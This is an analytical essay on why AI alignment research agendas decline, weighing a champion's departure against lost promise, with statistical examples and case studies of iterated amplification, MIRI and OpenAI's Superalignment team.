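# Champion departure or loss of promise: how to tell why an alignment research agenda declined

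## Two explanations for why an alignment agenda declines

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, even when those systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of their work belongs to research agendas, which are sets of linked problems that people pursue with a shared idea of how solving them would help align AI. In one agenda, two AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can pick out the truth. In another, researchers try to work out a mathematical theory of what an agent is.

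Alignment agendas vary widely in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the number of people working on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs, at more than 500. It puts the number at three for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a formal theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. The reviewers estimated that one to five people work on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, and named only Steve Byrnes. In the review's *Methodology*, they counted about 70 agendas in a field growing by around 20% a year.

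A small agenda often has a champion, a researcher who does or directs most of the work and argues for it in public. Sometimes the champion is part of the reason the work counts as a single agenda. Arb Research's criteria for grouping work into an agenda include similar methods, similar aims and "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

Several agendas have declined at about the time their champion departed. A champion departs when they stop working on the agenda, whether or not they also leave their employer or the field. An agenda declines when there is a lasting fall in work on its problems, under any name. The obvious explanation is that the departure caused the decline. The rival explanation is that the agenda had lost its promise, meaning the useful progress that further work could be expected to bring, so the champion and everyone else left it. Promise would then be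 a confounder, because its loss would cause both the departure and the decline and make one look like the cause of the other. The documents often support both explanations. For example, *2017 in review* (2018), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called one agenda "less obviously tractable" than the others and also mentioned that the researchers working on it had moved on to other projects.

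### Why a funder or successor would want to know

If the agenda declined because its champion left, it is probably a good use of a funder's money. The problems are still worth solving, so the funder should pay for a successor and get the champion's unwritten knowledge to them quickly. If the agenda had already lost its promise, the same grant would pay a young researcher to spend several years on problems that the last expert abandoned for good reason. The opposite mistake is just as bad, because a funder who takes every departure as a sign that the research has failed will let good agendas end when paying a successor would have kept them going.

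The British research funder ARIA has recently faced both a loss of promise and a champion's departure in one programme, Safeguarded AI, which works on mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems. In November 2025 it called off the selection of a team to do machine-learning research for the programme's second phase. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities this team would have built now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple was still in post, and ARIA cut this part of the work because it judged it less valuable than before. By April 2026 he had handed the directorship to Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start. ARIA kept the programme going under her, writing in *Term-limited by design* (2026) that its programmes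 "are designed to outlive their founders". Both accounts are ARIA's own, and it's too early to know whether either decision was right.

### Five causal structures and two counterfactual questions

Asking whether the departure or the lost promise caused the decline is slightly misleading, because it combines two counterfactual questions: would the agenda have declined if the champion had stayed, and would it have declined if its promise had held? The answers can be both yes or both no. The table gives an invented example of each of five ways the events could be related.

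| Structure | Example | Declines even if the champion stays? | Declines even if promise holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure causes decline | The one person who understands the formalism takes a government job, and the work stops. | No | Yes |
| Lost promise causes both | An impossibility proof convinces the champion and, independently, everyone else. | Yes | No |
| Decline causes departure | A company moves the agenda's engineers to a product, and the champion, left alone, resigns. | Yes | Yes, since promise played no part |
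| Lost promise causes departure, which causes decline | The champion loses faith and leaves; the colleagues still believe but can't manage without direction. | No | No |
| A third factor causes both | The only funder closes, and champion and team scatter to other jobs. | Yes | Yes |

Most arguments about particular agendas leave out the fourth row. Someone who says "it died because she left" and someone who says "it died because the idea stopped working" may both be right, since the loss of promise led to the departure, which ended the agenda. Persuading the champion to stay would have kept the agenda alive, though perhaps it should have been allowed to end.

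Asking what would have happened "had the champion stayed" is useful if we assume that the champion keeps working in earnest and that the agenda is as promising as it actually was. A champion who has lost faith and stays only for the salary will not do the same work as before.

Sometimes either cause alone would have been enough. Suppose the champion takes the government job in the same month that the impossibility proof appears, and nobody else could have carried on the work. The proof would have ended the agenda even if the champion had stayed, and without the proof there would still have been nobody to do the research. Both questions therefore get the answer "yes, it would have declined anyway", which can wrongly suggest that neither event was a cause. An agenda whose only funder closed gets the same answers. To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether the agenda would have survived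 if the champion had stayed and the agenda had kept its promise. The agenda that lost both would have survived, but the one that lost its funder would not. Reviving the first agenda would require repairing both causes.

Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The timing fits the explanation that departures caused the decline, but MIRI (2024) reported Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who quit, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI remained, and described people as "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products.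 On this account, a third factor, the company's priorities, deprived the work of resources and drove out the researchers. Leike and Kokotajlo both disagreed with the company's direction when they left, so their accounts aren't conclusive, though records could confirm a shortage of computing power. Leike's move may also not count as a departure in the sense used here, because by 2025 Arb Research listed Leike as head of a team on scalable alignment at the rival company Anthropic. It found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI.

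The departure of MIRI's own Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, looks more like a result of decline than a cause of it. MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), and the team left in mid-2024. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. Here too, the researchers left their employer but meant to keep working on the same problems.

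MIRI's decision had a different cause. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had watched AI capabilities advance and grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. People often cite shorter AI timelines (earlier expected dates for very powerful AI) as a third factor, alongside funding. A funding cut can end an agenda that is as promising as ever, but shorter timelines usually act by making the agenda less promising, because a result that arrives too late is of little use. They count as a separate cause only when they also have some other effect, such as drawing the champion into policy work that suddenly seems more urgent.

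### Why counting cases misleads

A funder with enough cases might hope to skip this analysis and compare how many agendas declined among those whose champions left and those whose champions stayed.

*The Experimental Ideal*, by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, shows what goes wrong with such comparisons. In a large American survey from 2005, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), while everyone else averaged 2.07. The difference is better explained by ill people going to hospital than by hospitals making people ill.

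The same reasoning carries over to agendas. Let Y be 1 if an agenda declines and 0 if it doesn't, and let D be 1 if its champion departs and 0 otherwise. Every agenda has two potential outcomes: Y₁, what happens to it if the champion departs, and Y₀, what happens to it if the champion stays. Writing E for an average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is just the share of agendas that decline:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

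In words:

**observed difference = effect of departure + difference that would have existed anyway**

The last term is the selection bias, which compares how the two groups would have fared if every champion had stayed. Nobody can observe E[Y₀ | D=1], the share of agendas abandoned by their champions that would have declined even if the champions had stayed. For any single agenda, we can observe the outcome with its champion or without, but not both.

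A hypothetical example shows how large the bias can get. Of 100 agendas, 50 are promising and 50 are not. Champions leave 10 of the promising agendas and 40 of the unpromising ones. Suppose departure has no effect, so 20% of promising agendas and 80% of unpromising ones decline whether the champion stays or leaves.

| | Promising | Unpromising | Total declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion left | 2 of 10 decline | 32 of 40 decline | 34 of 50 (68%) |
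| Champion stayed | 8 of 40 decline | 8 of 10 decline | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Agendas whose champion left decline more than twice as often as the others, a gap of 36 percentage points. The entire gap is selection bias, because departure has no effect by construction. Within each column, the gap disappears. Promising agendas decline 20% of the time whether or not their champion leaves, and unpromising ones decline 80% of the time.

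The bias can also run the other way. Some champions leave because the agenda is healthy enough to continue without them. If many do, the agendas they left would have done better than average had they stayed, so the comparison understates any harm their departures did.

A second problem would remain even if the groups started out equal. Christopher Winship and Stephen Morgan's *Estimation of Causal Effects* points out that the effect of a treatment may differ between those who get it and those who don't. Champions presumably find it easier to leave when a capable deputy is ready, as Ammann was at ARIA. An average over such cases would make departures look nearly harmless, and would be a poor guide to an agenda with one researcher and no deputy. A better comparison would use departures unrelated to an agenda's prospects, which is why economists have studied what happens to a field after a leading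 scientist dies.

### Real and perceived promise

Researchers and funders decide whether to continue an agenda based on its perceived promise, which is their belief about how much further work would achieve. The invented example treats promise as something anyone can observe, but this belief can be wrong. A successor's chance of making progress depends on the agenda's actual promise, so a loss of confidence can cause both the departure and the decline of an agenda that was still worth continuing. The second explanation would then correctly describe why the agenda declined, but abandoning it would still have been a mistake.

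People who know an agenda equally well can disagree about it. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on quick results from agent foundations, but the team they had sponsored chose to continue without them. The two sides didn't necessarily hold opposite views of the research, since a mathematician can reasonably stay with a long shot that beats their other options. Either way, one person's exit is a noisy measure of an agenda's promise.

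Funders have the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda, and admitted that it had trouble evaluating the technical quality of the work. It later renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years. The increase alone doesn't show whether MIRI's research had become more promising or Open Philanthropy had come to judge it differently.

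John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the errors tend to go in one direction. In his hypothetical example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it really knows. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and switches to governance. Bob works on debate, produces some modest but tangible results, and keeps his enthusiasm and funding. Wentworth argues that the field drifts towards easy problems over time, whether or not they matter, because tangible output is easier to measure than importance. A critical reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation by tractability. This is a reasonable objection, because an important problem on which nobody can make progress has little promise in the sense used here.

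But Wentworth also thinks that progress depends on who is trying, and that people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist see ways to make progress where most newcomers see none. If he is right, Alice's failure is weak evidence about what someone else could do. But if the champion is the only person able to make progress, their departure itself lowers the agenda's promise, and the two explanations can no longer be separated. To keep them separate, promise has to mean what further work would achieve if the champion, or someone equally able, did it.

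Imperfect judgement of promise also means that comparing only agendas of similar promise doesn't fully remove selection bias. Suppose an assessor sorts the same 100 agendas into promising and unpromising, and gets four in five right in every group. Among those the assessor calls promising, 50% of the abandoned agendas decline, compared with about 24% of the rest. Among those called unpromising, the figures are about 76% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 36 points to about 26 in each category, and the remaining gap could easily be mistaken for the effect of losing a champion, which is still zero in this example.

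## Dating the decline, the departure and the loss of confidence

The first step in explaining why an agenda declined is to establish three timelines: how much work people did on the agenda's problems, how involved the champion was, and how much progress people expected. Expectations indicate only perceived promise, since nobody can observe actual promise directly. Measures exist for all three, but most of them lag behind the changes they track, and some date the wrong event.

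### Measuring the work

Papers and forum posts are easy to count, but they appear well after the work behind them. Suppose an agenda's papers stop appearing in March 2020, and papers in its area take between 6 and 18 months to appear. The work would have stopped between September 2018 and September 2019. If the champion left in January 2019, we can't tell from the papers whether the work stopped before or after the departure.

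Small agendas also have bad years by luck. If researchers publish three papers a year on average, and papers arrive independently at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of one paper or none in a given year is e⁻³(1 + 3), or about 20%. The chance of at least one such year in five is about two in three, even if the underlying rate stays the same. The chance that two particular years are both this bad is only 4%, so only a lasting fall should count as a decline.

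Counting papers can make an active team look idle, because some work never reaches the public. The 2023 edition of the yearly shallow review listed nothing public from the theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, although the team was developing a framework for reasoning about how neural networks behave.

The yearly reviews are convenient because they cover the whole field, but comparing one year with the next is risky. Arb Research collected about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explained that the field had grown and the reviewers had searched harder. If the field's output grew by 20% between the last two reviews, that growth would have raised the count from 300 to 360. Most of the remaining increase, a factor of about 2.2, would have come from the harder search. An agenda's links could therefore have doubled over that period while the work on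 it shrank.

The reviewers also redrew their categories in 2025, splitting and merging agendas and making them "less charisma-based". An agenda known mainly by its champion is most likely to lose its entry this way, even if the work hasn't changed. Staff estimates are too coarse to help much. The 2025 review puts several theoretical agendas at between one and ten people, so one of them could shrink from ten researchers to one and stay in the same bracket.

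Citations tend to make a decline look later than it was, because researchers go on citing a well-known idea as history after people have stopped developing it. Searching for an agenda's name misses work that continues under a new name or inside a larger agenda, and catches unrelated work that uses the same words. Listing the agenda's open problems and looking for work on those is slower but safer.

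### Measuring involvement and expectations

Employment records give exact dates, but often for the wrong event. MIRI's Agent Foundations researchers, for example, kept working on the same problems after they left MIRI. A champion can also drop an agenda without changing jobs, or be its official lead while mostly doing other work. Lists of who is working on an agenda aren't much more reliable. In its 2025 review, Arb Research named ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, among the people working on extracting latent knowledge from AI models, although he held a US government post during the period the review covered.

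How the champion spent their time is better evidence, if drafts, code or colleagues can show it. Withdrawal is often gradual, so it helps to note separately when the champion began to pull back, when colleagues found out, and when the champion last worked on the agenda.

Changes in expectations leave the least evidence. Forecasts, grant proposals and internal plans are dated, but few people record a loss of confidence on the day it happens. A public statement of doubt shows only that the person had doubts by then. Someone can also have low expectations without having lost confidence. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He took the job anyway because he thought success would greatly reduce the risk from AI. The relevant events for the timeline are a fall in someone's estimate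 or the arrival of something better to work on.

The timeline should track the champion's expectations separately from those of colleagues and funders, because an agenda that only its champion had given up on might have survived if the champion had stayed.

### The order test

If the work or the expectations fell before the champion departed, that is evidence that the departure didn't start the decline. MIRI's retreat from alignment research, for example, began around three years before its Agent Foundations team left, so the team's exit can't have started it. A later departure can still make a decline worse. An agenda might shrink from ten researchers to seven as confidence falls, and then to none when the champion leaves.

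The test compares ranges of dates. If expectations fell sometime in 2019 and the champion left between mid-2019 and mid-2020, the ranges overlap and the order is unknown. Narrowing the ranges is usually more useful than collecting more papers.

The test is much less informative when the departure comes first. If a champion leaves a year before output falls, the departure may have caused the fall, or the champion may have foreseen it. Champions usually know their agendas better than anyone else, and they can notice that a problem is intractable long before a colleague says so in print. They also hear early about funding cuts and changes in a company's priorities.

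Anticipation can also skew the test in the other direction. Suppose a champion tells the group in January that they will leave in September. Students choose other topics in the spring, the funder declines to renew the grant in the summer, and the work has already shrunk by the champion's last day. The departure caused all of this, but it comes last on the timeline. Using the date of the announcement instead of the last day corrects the order, though the news is harder to date if it spread by rumour.

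Colleagues' expectations have the same weakness, since colleagues may think an agenda has poor prospects because they expect its champion to leave. It would be more useful to know how much progress they would have expected if the champion had stayed, but few of them will have written that down.

### The case of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, Christiano's best-known early plan for alignment, shows how wrong a timeline can be. The plan is meant to let people supervise an AI that is more capable than they are. A person starts with a weak AI assistant that they trust. They break a hard question into easier ones, give these to many copies of the assistant, and combine the answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together can do more than one assistant can. Developers then train a new assistant on what the group produces, a step called distillation,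 and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant.

A forum user posted *Paul's research agenda FAQ* in July 2018, and Christiano endorsed it as a reasonable account of his views. It compares each round to taking two steps forward and one step back. The new assistant is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the group training it, so the group can still check its reasoning. The group checks at random, because thorough checks take a lot of work, and penalises the assistant heavily if it finds anything subversive. Whether an assistant would stay trustworthy through many rounds was an open question.

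In 2021 Christiano described how his own confidence in the plan had changed. The table sets his dates beside the publications and his jobs.

| Date | Published work | Christiano's involvement | Christiano's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Early blog posts | Moves towards applied work | Sees a big open problem in keeping the AI's learning aligned |
| Until mid-2017 | Further blog posts | Leads alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 | Finds it plausible that something like the plan will work without too many big changes |
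| Early 2018 | | Remains at OpenAI | Thinks the plan needs more fundamental extra ingredients |
| Rest of 2018 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique, the FAQ, Ajeya Cotra's summary, a paper by Christiano and colleagues | Remains at OpenAI | Discusses the problems with colleagues |
| 2021 | Write-ups of the plan's limits and of a successor | Leaves OpenAI, works full-time at ARC | Calls the plan plausible but not fleshed out |

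Christiano's expectations had already fallen by the time of the 2018 burst of interest, which someone with only the publications would take for the height of confidence. The FAQ called the agenda "one of the most exciting and promising approaches" to AI safety months after Christiano had concluded that something fundamental was missing. It openly named a major open problem, how to get an AI to describe its own reasoning comprehensibly, and added that Christiano was concentrating on this. But open problems are normal in a young agenda, so listing them doesn't show that Christiano had once been more hopeful.

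Even the dates of the 2018 posts need checking. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page, which collects the discussion forum's posts about the plan, dates Cotra's summary to 30 November. But the FAQ, which the page dates to 1 July, already recommends a summary by Cotra as an introduction. The November date is probably that of a repost, in which case counting posts by forum date would place the summary at least five months too late.

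The publications from 2021 are even more misleading, because they date Christiano's loss of confidence about three years late and make it look simultaneous with his departure from OpenAI. In March of that year he published an article that discussed limits of iterated amplification and presented a different method. On 27 April, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) made public that he was working full-time at ARC. These dates make it look as if he found the flaws and moved on within a few weeks, and one forum reader took the March article to mean that he had run into problems and switched to a new paradigm. Christiano replied that he saw the two methods as largely continuous. He explained elsewhere that the recent write-ups were mostly an attempt to catch up in public with what he already thought.

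Checking his job history would not have corrected the mistake. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, a single period that includes both his optimism and his doubts. During that time he also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the now standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, so his title doesn't show how much of his time he spent on amplification.

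#### Why his expectations fell

Christiano recalled discussing one of the main difficulties at a workshop in about 2016, using the example of an AI that learns to translate from an enormous body of text. To check its translations, an overseer would divide the text among assistants, who would each report what they had learned from their share. Justifying any particular translation requires these reports, but they are too large for the trained model to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce for each translation. Christiano at first thought that amplification might do the learning itself. He later saw it as providing, at best, a well-informed starting point that some other process would have to update from evidence. He also came to believe that the tree of smaller questions couldn't grow without limit, because its usable size depends on how capable the models are.

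These difficulties didn't lower everyone's expectations equally. Christiano mostly discussed them with his OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving, who he thought was never as worried. Irving wanted a method that would be good enough in practice, while Christiano wanted one that would hold up in the worst case. A timeline of the field's confidence in the plan would average over people applying different standards.

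#### Applying the order test

Christiano's expectations fell between mid-2017 and early 2018, well before he left OpenAI in 2021. This order is evidence against his departure being the first cause of whatever decline followed.

Christiano moved towards applied work in 2016, but he still spent some time on theory and was an author of the 2018 paper. Dating his departure to 2016 would therefore wrongly place it before his loss of confidence. He said his views changed slowly after 2016 in large part because he had less time for theory, so he might have lost confidence sooner if he had stayed with it. Even a champion's partial withdrawal can delay a loss of confidence, as well as result from one.

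He denied that he returned from applied work to theory because he had lost confidence in the plan. He said he had put theory aside for a while to help get applied work going, and that he went back for a variety of reasons, which did not include a new belief that the algorithms weren't ready. The dates partly support him, because by 2021 he had held that belief for about three years and had stayed at OpenAI throughout. But he was recalling events from several years earlier, and such testimony is weak evidence about motives. He also suggested that even if he had stayed in applied work, he would probably have replaced the algorithm in the 2018 plan eventually, only more slowly.

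His later moves are little evidence about iterated amplification, because by then he was working on other things. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he joined because he saw a risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and thought OpenAI could help reduce it. A champion with that worry might be as likely to leave a promising agenda as a failing one.

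### What became of the idea

Whether iterated amplification has declined depends partly on which work counts. In 2021 Christiano presented a successor, imitative generalization, in which an AI finds the background knowledge that people would need to answer a question well. He thought it rested on very similar assumptions, so work on it probably belongs to the same agenda. Recursive reward modelling is harder to classify. It also uses AI assistance to help people evaluate an AI, but people judge the AI's actions by their results, so the AI can act on intuitions that nobody understands. Christiano considered this a different research paradigm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) nonetheless groups it with iterated amplification, as ways of breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise.

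By 2023 ARC's theory team had turned to explaining the behaviour of neural networks, and there was little sign of research on the original plan in LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* collection. In an April 2024 copy of the collection, the newest posts were three from 2023. One was course material on breaking down tasks. Another was a question about whether AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task on its own, should "update us towards researching IDA" (iterated distillation and amplification). The question suggests that IDA was not an active area of research at the time.

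Arb Research's 2025 review has no entry for iterated amplification and doesn't include it in the "graveyard" of inactive work. Its section on using AI to solve alignment lists debate and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Parts of Christiano's plan may survive elsewhere in the review. Google DeepMind has a safety team for "amplified oversight", and a paper on gathering human feedback through "interactive decomposition" is listed under data quality. These labels alone don't show that either line of work came from Christiano's plan.

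A search for the idea finds papers from 2026 that treat it in quite different ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it in one sentence of background, as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones, and then develops its own method. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the idea in its system. An AI agent splits a complicated task into a tree of small decisions, and the user only has to choose between options or rank them. The agent carries these preferences through the tree, so a person who couldn't specify the whole task can still direct it. The paper cites the 2018 work by Christiano and colleagues as an inspiration for this step.

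*SAGE-32B* (2026) would be a false positive in a keyword count. Its "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline uses a large model to generate five million examples of multi-step tool use, then trains a smaller model on them. The name is almost identical to that of Christiano's plan, but the aim is to make a small model better at using tools, and no person learns to supervise something more capable. The same count could easily miss the paper that borrows Christiano's idea.

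Christiano is once again executive director of ARC, which now develops methods for analysing the inside of neural networks. He left OpenAI in 2021 and still regarded iterated amplification as a live research direction that year. By 2025 it no longer had its own entry, so it probably declined as a separate agenda between those years. He clearly lost confidence before both his departure and the decline, but these dates don't show whether the work had already begun to decline when he left.

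## How far to trust the reasons researchers give for leaving

The dates in Christiano's case show that he lost confidence before he left OpenAI, but they don't show why he left. We can ask a researcher for the reason, but an answer such as "the approach had stopped working" contains a claim about the speaker's motive and a claim about the agenda, and either can be true without the other. A champion who left mainly because of a new baby may still be right that the research had stalled. Another may sincerely quit over an obstacle that a successor gets past within a year. We need to know the real motive to explain the decline, while a funder considering paying a successor mostly needs to know whether the claim about the agenda is true.

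### What people tell their employers

The closest research concerns ordinary employees. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, studied a year of departures from a university. Each leaver's personnel file held a form on which the supervisor had picked one reason for the departure. Campion sent questionnaires to the supervisors and the leavers 3 to 15 months after the departures, and told the leavers to ignore what they had said to their bosses or colleagues when they left. The table shows some of the reasons, each as a share of all the reasons from the same source.

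| Reason | Personnel files | Supervisors, asked later | Leavers, asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Moved away | 15.0% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

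Part of the gap between the first and last columns came from how the forms were filled in. Supervisors completed them, could choose only one reason, and had to write an explanation if they chose dissatisfaction with supervision. But when Campion let them give as many reasons as they liked, they still hardly ever blamed supervision. The reasons in the files and those the leavers gave overlapped in 71% of cases but matched completely in only 37%, so an official reason is more often incomplete than plainly false.

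Exit interviews record the leaver's own words, but they aren't much more reliable. In a 1969 study described by König, Richter and Isak in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, Lefkowitz and Katz compared what leavers said in exit interviews with their answers to a later questionnaire. The two matched only weakly, and the leavers seemed to have held back opinions and given more socially acceptable reasons in the interviews. Hinrichs compared several sources of reasons for professional employees' resignations over three years and found no significant correlation between the mix of reasons from management's exit interviews and the mix from a follow-up questionnaire, according to Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988) in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*.

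Senior people may be the most guarded. Giacalone and his co-authors asked 99 employees how they felt about twelve aspects of their jobs, and how much of that they would express in an exit interview, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). On the topic of their immediate supervisor, managers who thought well of the supervisor averaged 4.56, and managers who didn't averaged 3.22. The gap among other staff was much smaller, 3.94 against 3.67. The sample was small and the answers were only intentions, but a champion with a team and a reputation has more in common with the managers than with the other staff.

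In *Exit Interviews*, Johns talked to ten editorial staff who were leaving a publisher in Sydney, and all of them were careful to leave on good terms. Some wanted a reference or might want to come back, and all worried about the colleagues they were leaving behind. The pressure to leave on good terms is probably stronger in alignment, a small field where a former employer may later be a collaborator, reviewer or funder.

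A friendly exit may also affect what people say afterwards. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned, and the 67 who were given an exit interview complained less about their old employer. The interviews may not have caused this, because whether people got one depended partly on how they had resigned.

### What people know about their own motives

Someone with no employer to please can still be mistaken about why they left. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explaining a choice mostly infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Of the shoppers, 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost.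 They explained their choices by things like the quality of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everybody denied that it had mattered.

People often read too much into this result. If position had no effect, about 25% of the shoppers would have chosen each pair, so position could have changed only about one choice in five. Most of the shoppers who denied its influence may have been right. A commenter on *The Limits of Introspection* raised a similar doubt about an earlier experiment, in which people who had taken a dummy pill tolerated electric shocks four times as strong as a control group did. Only three of twelve connected the pill with their tolerance, but the commenter asked whether those three were enough to explain the difference between the groups.

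A reanalysis of one related experiment found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article's legacy mixed and noted that no research programme was continuing its work. In their own method, they asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Many missed the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and these explanations differed very little from explanations of real choices.

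*Telling More Than We Can Know* opens with questions that include "Why did you take that job?", but a career decision takes more thought than choosing between pairs of stockings, as shoppers did in one of the studies it describes. Researchers think about leaving for months, talk it over with colleagues and sometimes write down the arguments, so they can probably report which considerations they had in mind. It is harder to know how much each one counted, and an explanation of a decline usually depends on that.

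Bevan, Barber and Robinson (1997), in *Keeping the Best*, a guide for employers, warn that people who leave a job often justify the decision afterwards, and that their memories become distorted after even a short time. A late statement is therefore less likely to be merely polite than an early one, but more likely to be wrong.

A researcher who has started a new project has another reason to think badly of the old one. A low opinion of the old agenda makes the switch look wise and helps persuade funders and students to follow. This can happen to honest researchers too, because people tend to look harder for flaws in a plan they have just given up.

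### Reasons that bear on the agenda and reasons that don't

Researchers may say they left because of the agenda, the employer, their personal life or a better opportunity. Only reasons about the agenda are direct evidence about its promise, so a statement like Jessica Taylor's on MIRI's machine-learning agenda is worth reading closely. Geoffrey Irving gave family reasons for leaving the UK AI Security Institute, which are not evidence about the quality of the research there.

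Complaints about an employer can be sincere and well-founded but irrelevant to the research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit within weeks and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). Unlike the leavers in Sydney, they were clearly not protecting their relations with their employers. But a researcher could believe everything they said and still think that every alignment agenda at both companies was worth pursuing.

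A better opportunity is the hardest reason to interpret. Bevan and colleagues point out that "finding another job" leaves out whatever made the person start looking. A champion may switch because the old agenda got worse or because something else got better, and only the first is a loss of promise. The switch shows roughly how the champion ranked the two options, unless salary, location or job security decided it.

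Most people have more than one reason for leaving. Campion's leavers gave 1.67 each on average. *Narrative agency in retirement interviews*, which interviewed the same people repeatedly after they had left work, found that those who left voluntarily tended to mix self-interested motives, such as escaping a dissatisfying job, with altruistic ones, such as freeing the job for somebody else. It is more useful to ask a former champion about each reason, "Would you have stayed if this one thing had been different?", than to ask for the main one.

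### Testing a statement

A statement a researcher made before leaving is more reliable than a later one, because they didn't yet have a departure to justify. It can also show that they had a doubt long before they left. If a champion worked happily for three years with the same doubt, something else probably explains why they left when they did.

Statements that name a specific technical obstacle are also more valuable, because other researchers can check them. One of Christiano's difficulties was that "the reports are too large for the model to memorise", and his reasons for leaving don't affect whether that is true. A statement like "I became less excited" depends entirely on the speaker's honesty and self-knowledge.

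A champion who calls several years of their own work a failure probably means it, because they lose some reputation by saying so. They lose less once they have a new agenda, and may even gain some in a community that admires people for admitting mistakes.

A reason that leavers give may be just as common among people who stay. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared a hospital's exit interviews with a study that followed both nurses who resigned and nurses who stayed, and identified the lack of a comparison with stayers as a weakness of the interviews. At one large public organisation, Bevan and his colleagues found that leavers were not significantly less satisfied with their pay than people who meant to stay. A leaver's complaint about pay there might have been true without explaining why they left. Similarly, if everyone who remains on an agenda shares the champion's doubts,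 those doubts don't explain why the champion left and the others didn't.

Finally, when several people give the same reason for leaving, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached that conclusion independently. This is hard to establish in a field where most people read each other's drafts.

### The case of impact measures

An impact measure penalises an AI for changing the world more than its task needs. If a robot's only instruction is to cross a room, it has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. Listing everything it shouldn't break would take too long, so researchers looked for a general penalty on large side effects. Two of the main people working on this were Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University who began in 2018, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. The podcast AXRP interviewed Krakovna in May 2021 about two of her papers on the subject.

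Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures impact by how much an action changes what the agent is able to achieve. The designers generate some auxiliary goals at random and score each action like this:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking the action, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the agent loses points for becoming either more or less capable. This is meant to discourage it from gathering power.

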